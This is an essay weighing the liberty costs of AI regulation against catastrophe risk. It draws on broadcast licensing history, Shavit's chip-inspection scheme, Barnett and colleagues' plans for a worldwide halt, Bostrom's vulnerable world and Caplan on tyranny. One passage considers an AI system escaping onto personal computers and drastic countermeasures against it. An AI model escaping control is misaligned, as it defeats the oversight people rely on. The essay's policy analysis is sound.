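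In 1931 the Federal Radio Commission took a Los Angeles station off the air because its preacher, Robert Shuler, used it to attack city officials, Catholics and Jews. An appeals court upheld the decision. In 1972 President Nixon told aides that The Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licences, and his allies soon challenged two of them. The company kept both after an expensive fight. In September 2025 the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) suggested that stations could face consequences over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended his show within hours, although no official had issued an order that a court could review. It brought the show back within a week.

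The Daily Economy argues that licensing let three networks dominate American television for decades, and that cable, which it describes as outside the FCC's jurisdiction, ended their dominance. But the FCC regulated cable from the 1960s and held back its growth in large cities to protect existing broadcasters. This makes broadcasting a better example of regulatory capture than the article suggests.

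Broadcast licensing did not end free debate in America, partly because newspapers never needed a licence. Nixon could threaten the Washington Post's television stations, but he could not stop the paper from reporting on Watergate. An AI law that left smaller and older models unlicensed would preserve a similar outlet, although people might find those models a poor substitute for the licensed ones.

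### Where AI belongs among these precedents

| | Phone records | Aircraft and medicines | Broadcasting | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rules public? | Not as the government applied them | Yes | Yes, but officials can press stations privately | Some would be under the bills in Congress; the 2026 framework is not |
| Is there a technical standard? | No | Yes | For signals, not for programmes | Only in part |
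| Who can realistically sue? | Nobody, until the leak | The producer | The station | The developer, but rarely its users |
| Whom do officials watch? | The public | Producers | Producers | Mostly developers, so far |
| Does the rule affect speech? | Yes, by discouraging calls | Seldom | Yes | Yes |

Most proposed AI laws target a few large developers, so they resemble aircraft certification more than the phone-records programme. That would change if officials began to monitor everyone who downloads or runs a model. AI oversight is also becoming more secretive when it should be more open. Leicht reports that the June 2026 executive order has the NSA decide which models concern national security, and that the government plans to classify those decisions.

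AI also lacks a standard as firm as the one-in-a-billion rule. Amodei wants something like aircraft testing for models, but aviation's rules rest on decades of crash investigations and on physics that engineers understand. Even AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass its hardest cyber test. If expert testers can be that wrong, a regulator will have to rely heavily on judgement, which is harder for a court to check than a measurement.

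The other serious difference between aircraft and chatbots is that chatbots produce political speech. A president gains little by controlling an aircraft's certificate, but a chatbot with a billion users resembles a television network. A narrow legal definition of catastrophic risk would not stop a private threat like the one to ABC, because a developer could still fear a slow or hostile review.

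### Franklin's remark about liberty and safety

Opponents of security laws often quote Benjamin Franklin, who wrote that people who give up "essential Liberty, to purchase a little temporary Safety" deserve neither. He was writing for the Pennsylvania Assembly in November 1755, when settlers on the frontier were under attack. The Assembly wanted to pay for their defence with a tax on land, including the Penn family's vast estates, but the governor, whom the Penns had appointed, kept vetoing it. The family preferred to offer a sum of money if the Assembly gave up its claim to tax them.

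The legal writer Benjamin Wittes has pointed out that the liberty Franklin was defending was an elected legislature's power to govern, which the legislature wanted so that it could pay for security. A supporter of AI regulation could compare the Penns' offer to the voluntary commitments of AI companies that would prefer to avoid a binding law. Critics of regulation can answer that Franklin's sentence makes sense apart from its origin, and that he was also resisting an unelected executive.

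Neither reading of Franklin's warning settles whether to regulate AI, because the warning is only about giving up "essential" liberty for "a little temporary" safety. Someone who quotes it against a licensing law has to show that training a frontier model without permission is an essential liberty, and that protection from an engineered pandemic would be small and temporary. Someone who thinks the warning doesn't apply has to show that the law would leave essential liberties alone, which the NSA's phone-records programme did not.

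## How much surveillance enforcement would need, and how to weigh it against catastrophe

Most of the AI rules before Congress would require monitoring only a few companies, but critics doubt that enforcement could stay that narrow. How broad it would have to be depends on what a government is trying to prevent.

| Aim | What officials would need to watch | Who would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Test a few large developers | Their models, safety plans and incident reports | A handful of companies |
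| Track large clusters of chips | Who owns advanced chips and what large training runs they do | Chipmakers and data-centre owners |
| Halt dangerous training worldwide | Chip factories, data centres and AI research in every country, and possibly home computers | Many companies and researchers, and perhaps the public |

Testing models is the least intrusive form of enforcement. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate 35 tools for controlling AI by how ready the technology is. They see no technical obstacle to compulsory reports on what a model can do, tests by outsiders or protected channels for whistleblowers.

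Evaluators see only the models a company shows them. A developer could pass every test with one model while secretly training another in a rented data centre. An employee might report it, but a government that wanted to be sure would have to track the chips used for training.

### Checking chips without reading the data

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this (Chinchilla was a language model of the time). It would work like this:

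1. Governments keep a register of who owns each advanced AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips.
2. At random moments, built-in software on each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The owner keeps the snapshot, and the chip records a short code that identifies it, like a fingerprint.
3. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the weights.
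4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check that nobody has tampered with them and collect the fingerprints.
5. The developer shows that its records would produce weights with those fingerprints, and the inspectors rerun short stretches of the training to check.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The final check would run on computers that both sides trust and have no outside connection. Inspectors would learn whether the run had obeyed the rules without seeing the company's data or weights.

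Shavit calculated how many inspectors this would take, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as a leading chip of 2023, and a rule on training runs of 10^25 operations. A month-long run of that size would occupy about 1,300 chips, or one in 7,800. About 95% of the chips in the run would take at least one snapshot during the month. Inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or roughly 232,000 a year, for a 90% chance of finding a chip with a snapshot from the run. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors could cover the world, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

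The number of inspectors grows in step with the world's computing power. With ten times as much, the same rule would need about 2,320.

The design had several unsolved problems when Shavit published it. Nobody had found a secure way to prove that a training record was genuine. The software couldn't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to exempt some of their chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might never have the necessary features.

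The scheme can't detect small training runs, which Shavit counts as a protection against authoritarian governments. But inspectors could use the scheme to enforce almost any rule about large runs. Shavit gives the example of checking whether training data contain code for cyberattacks, and a government could use the same check to look for banned books. The design protects a company's secrets from inspectors, but only the law can limit what inspectors may look for.

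### What a worldwide halt would take

Barnett and his co-authors want governments to prepare for a halt before they need one. They compare five plans, all of which require substantial control over computing power. Most also require limits on publishing model weights.

In one plan, governments act only after AI has done serious harm. They would then have to monitor computing worldwide and ban research into more efficient training methods, since better methods let people do more with fewer chips. Enforcing the research ban could mean monitoring AI researchers' computers and tracking their locations and employers.

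Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking researchers. But they give their lowest rating, meaning that important parts of the technology don't yet exist, to chips that could report their own location or enforce limits on their use. A government that had to act quickly would therefore find it easier to track researchers than to build chips that reveal only whether someone has broken the rules.

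Another plan would stop production of new AI chips. The factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rival countries could use satellites or electricity data to confirm that a factory had shut. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or research. Hardly anyone would need to be watched, but everyone who wanted more computing power for harmless purposes would also lose out.

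The production ban assumes that the world may not yet have built enough hardware for dangerous AI. That was easier to believe in mid-2025 than after the attack on Hugging Face. Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years, so a ban becomes less useful the longer governments wait.

They hope to leave home computers alone, but if very capable models had already spread, or dangerous AI needed little computing power, governments might have to limit sales of gaming hardware or monitor some of it. The worst case is an AI system that has escaped onto personal computers. For that, they suggest studying measures such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons, though they aren't sure that anything would work.

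### Whether modest rules must end in total control

Howard argues that governments can't enforce limits on training without surveilling all the world's computers. The graphics chips that people buy for games can also train AI, and in 2023 gaming machines had more total computing power than AI data centres. Volunteers could link their machines over the internet, as they have for scientific projects such as Folding@home. He quotes Shavit's warning that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing people's use of their personal computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

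Shavit was warning about rules on how people use existing models. He wants to monitor large training runs so that governments don't have to police personal computers. Howard would regulate use, but he avoids that policing by punishing people after they do harm instead of trying to stop every offence in advance. A law on training can also miss some runs and still catch the largest ones.

Linking home computers is also a poor way to train a large model. The data-centre chips of 2023 could exchange data about 14 times as fast as the best gaming chips, and home internet connections would add further delays. By Shavit's figures, a run of 10^25 operations would take one leading chip of that year about 115,000 days. If a volunteer's computer did a hundredth as much useful work, the run would take 115,000 volunteers 100 days, and a run of 10^27 operations would take 11.5 million volunteers the same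 time. Nobody could organise that many people in secret, and officials could act against the organisers without searching anyone's computer.

More efficient training is a stronger reason to expect surveillance to spread. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year. After five years, a month-long run that once needed 1,300 of Shavit's chips would need about five. To keep the same chance of catching it, roughly 50,000 inspectors, instead of 232, would have to check more than a third of the world's chips every month.

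Shavit proposes concentrating on the newest and largest training runs, which will probably still need many chips. That would work if the main danger always came from the most capable models, as it might with loss of control. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous however old it is, so the approach wouldn't work for that threat. Monitoring gives time to prepare defences against it, but a government that insisted on permanent prevention would have to watch smaller and smaller users.

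Open weights shorten the time, because a rule on training can't stop anyone from using a model that is already public. Shavit's warning applies fully to a government that tries to stop every misuse of such a model. A government would do better to prevent the most dangerous releases and prepare for the rest to spread. Even this would need agreements with other countries whose developers publish weights.

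Brian Chau goes further than Howard. Responding to the same white paper in From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, he reads its warnings about unexpected abilities, unsafe deployment and the spread of models as descriptions of freedom. Yet he concedes that a crackdown on AI and hardware companies "at least doesn't include normal users", and he thinks it would work unless legislators, voters or courts stopped it. If he is right, enforcement doesn't require total control. He still worries that officials would capture the companies and make them censor people, which is a reason to limit the regulator's powers.

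Modest rules don't have to lead to total control, because the pressure towards it comes from insisting that nobody anywhere may ever build or use a dangerous model.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers when a government might have good reason to insist on that. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

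To show what a black ball might be like, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would fail because students would rediscover the secret, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass. Even if almost everyone behaved well, a few people would destroy cities.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

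- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation, especially when countries' security is at stake.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

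Milder precautions would help with some dangers, but he doesn't think they would be enough for all of them. Secrets leak, and punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. Even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from such easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because very few people could be enough to cause it. He concludes that protection against the whole range of possible black balls would take both extremely effective preventive policing to stop individuals and strong global governance to stop governments from racing to build the same weapon.

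Bostrom describes one form such policing could take, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI would examine the recordings as they arrived. If it detected something suspicious, an officer would review the recording and could send the police. At $140 a person, monitoring 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom puts the cost at less than 1% of world output.

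AI could create either kind of danger. Bostrom lists it among the technologies that might give states an incentive to enter a disastrous race, while an open-weight model that let one person make a pandemic virus would be more like the easy bomb. But making a virus also requires physical materials, so governments would have something narrower to monitor. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so the public would not need to own the machines. Howard, who opposes AI surveillance, also supports securing DNA printers.

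Bostrom's conclusions are more cautious than his freedom tags suggest. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers one reason for more surveillance and global governance without judging whether they would be good overall. He deliberately says little about their dangers, but accepts that they could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a world government fell into the wrong hands, it could be "game over for political progress".

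He also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch the system on. One safeguard would be to design it to work only with the permission of several independent bodies.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, questions two of his assumptions, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological progress may not have to continue. The first point is less reassuring when a weapon takes fewer people to use. If one person in a million wanted mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. That would matter little if an attack took a large team, but it would be far too many if each could act alone.

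### Permanent tyranny as a catastrophe

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treats lasting dictatorship as a global catastrophe in itself. He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand (quoted by Caplan on Econlib, 2008).

Past totalitarian regimes didn't last that long. Caplan points out on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. AI could make such easing less likely, since a system trained to enforce a dictator's wishes might keep doing so after he died.

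Free countries also make it harder for a dictatorship to last, because they show its people another way to live and give some of them somewhere to go. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to do this. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that people who suffered under a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

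Caplan fears that "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government". He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows how often moderation or inaction would have been better. This is a serious objection to putting all the world's chips under one authority, but a much weaker one to an American testing law, which would leave every other country independent. The objection also doesn't rule out a treaty under which rivals inspect each other's chip factories.

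His 5% estimate also calls for caution. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it comes to about 0.05% a decade. Caplan admits that it involves guesswork, and he made it long before today's AI. He also doubted that AI was a greater threat to anyone's life than air travel, so his argument depends heavily on the danger being "overblown". If the danger is real, doing nothing is no longer the moderate choice. Caplan says he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global risks will end in totalitarianism.

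A newer version of the objection concerns drastic controls on chips. Advocates of slowing AI often compare a large risk of extinction with a delay that hardly matters over the long run, which makes slowing down look obviously right. But this comparison leaves out how governments would do it. Whoever controlled the world's chips would hold enormous power and might use it to stay in office permanently, especially if democracy was already weakening. The resulting society could contain so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction.

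Comparing chips with uranium doesn't remove this worry. A government can guard a nuclear power station without watching the people who use its electricity, but counting AI chips doesn't reveal what people use them for. Shavit's scheme tries to solve this for large training runs, but for most other uses officials would have to look at what people were doing. The objection is therefore strongest against controls on everything people do with chips. It doesn't rule out export controls or identity checks on the biggest cloud computing customers.

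It also weakens the judge's reasoning in the Progressive case, which relied on people being able to overthrow a dictator. If AI made that impossible, wrongly restricting a technology could be as permanent a mistake as wrongly releasing it.

### An invented comparison

Either choice could end in disaster, so it helps to put numbers on the risks of both. The percentages below are invented. If permanent tyranny is w times as bad as catastrophe, each policy's expected harm is its chance of catastrophe plus w times its chance of tyranny.

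| Policy | Catastrophe | Permanent tyranny | Harm if w = 0.25 | Harm if w = 1 | Harm if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 5% | 2% | 5.5 | 7 | 15 |
| Moderate rules | 3% | 2.5% | 3.6 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| Strict rules | 1% | 7% | 2.8 | 8 | 36 |

Strict rules beat moderate ones when 1 + 7w is less than 3 + 2.5w, so w must be below about 0.44. Moderate rules beat no rules when 3 + 2.5w is less than 5 + 2w, so w must be below 4. Someone who thinks the two disasters are equally bad, or that tyranny is three times as bad, should therefore choose moderate rules.

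The right value of w depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If it means human extinction, many people would put w below 1, because people under a tyranny are at least alive. If it means Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population dying, w could be well above 1, because the survivors could rebuild and perhaps live freely again. Two people who agree about how bad tyranny is can therefore disagree about policy if they have different catastrophes in mind.

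Changing a single estimate can also change which option ranks best. If w stays at 1 but strict rules carry a 4% chance of tyranny instead of 7%, their expected harm falls to 5 and they become the best choice. If the estimates for strict rules stay the same but moderate rules cut the chance of catastrophe only to 4.8%, the expected harm of moderate rules rises to 7.3 and having no rules becomes the best choice. Nobody can estimate these chances so precisely. Even the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues produced an interval almost 13 percentage points wide for power centralisation.

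The chance of tyranny without rules matters too, because companies or officials could use unregulated AI to take power. If that chance were 3% instead of 2%, moderate rules would be better than none on both catastrophe and tyranny, whatever the value of w.

The sum leaves out harms that strict rules would cause even if no tyrant ever appeared, such as intruding on researchers' privacy and delaying the benefits of AI. Those harms might outweigh a small advantage for strict rules.

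### Whose liberty, and whose safety

Calculations like this assume that a society can trade liberty for safety. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, distinguishes the idea of a trade-off from the image of a pair of scales, and considers both flawed. But Wittes notes in *Against A Crude Balance* that opponents of security measures often keep using the image of scales even while rejecting it.

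In a 2003 article about the response to the September 11 attacks, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised talk of a "new balance" between liberty and safety. One of his objections is that the people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain safety. A majority may feel that it has made a hard sacrifice even though a minority bears nearly all of the loss.

AI rules could divide the burden just as unevenly, and a single national figure for liberty lost would hide this. A testing law would put most of the burden on rich companies that chose to build risky products. A worldwide halt might put it on a few thousand researchers, some of whom had never worked on anything dangerous. The order that took Fable offline in June 2026 restricted, by its terms, only foreign nationals.

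Waldron also asks whether the loss of liberty makes anyone safer. People may support a harsh measure because it looks like action. The phone-records programme took some privacy from millions of Americans and did almost nothing for counterterrorism. Banning sales of powerful home computers could fail in the same way if criminals could rent the chips they needed abroad.

Secrecy makes it harder to weigh surveillance against the risk of catastrophe. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, argues that because the executive controls state secrets, outsiders may be unable to check its decisions even afterwards. If officials classify the tests that justify an AI rule, the public can see what it has lost but can't tell whether the rule has reduced any danger.

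Finally, a stronger state can make people less safe. If the police use AI to arrest a dissident, the dissident loses safety as well as liberty. In *Safety and Security*, Waldron warns that the vagueness of the word "security" is dangerous when people discuss trade-offs. An official who promises more security should have to say who will be protected and from what.

Defenders of security measures have a good reply in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, which argues that on the classical view of the social contract, people accept government in order to be safe, so safety is a precondition of liberty and not its rival. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron considers the related question of whether people can enjoy any rights without security. People killed by an engineered pandemic can't exercise any rights. But the safety that liberty requires includes safety from the police, so the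 argument can't justify every power a government asks for.

The invented comparison can still be useful despite these objections, which raise three questions to ask before filling it in: whom a rule would burden, how it would reduce the danger, and who could check whether it had.

### Measures that protect both, and the cost of waiting

Some measures improve safety without reducing liberty. When a software company fixes a security flaw, it protects its customers from criminals and from any government that would have used the flaw to spy on them. Whistleblowers with a protected channel can report a dangerous model, and they can also report an official who pressures a developer to censor a model.

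Monitoring can sometimes replace a heavier restriction. Shavit points out that a government unable to tell harmful training from useful training may stop selling chips to a whole country. If Chinese companies could prove that they used American chips only for agreed purposes, the two governments might lift some of those bans. Inspections would take away some of the companies' privacy but give them access to chips they can't buy now.

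Waiting can also lead to more surveillance. Barnett and colleagues argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures, if it were possible at all. Bostrom similarly argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it keeps officials from rushing through a worse one in a crisis.

But the next government could misuse a system built in calm times, and governments tend to keep emergency powers. The safest preparations would be of little use against the public. Trained inspectors, a register of large chip clusters and a law that sets time limits on emergency orders would all help in a crisis, and none of them requires officials to read anyone's messages. A network of cameras installed in advance and left off until an emergency is much more dangerous.

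The invented comparison left out the possibility that a catastrophe could itself bring tyranny, by making people accept powers they would otherwise refuse. Suppose one catastrophe in four had that result. The chance of permanent tyranny would then rise to 3.25% both without rules and with moderate ones. Moderate rules would be better than none, however much worse than catastrophe someone thought tyranny was, because they also make catastrophe less likely. The case for strict rules would barely improve, because although they prevent most of the catastrophes, their own chance of producing a tyranny would still be 7%.
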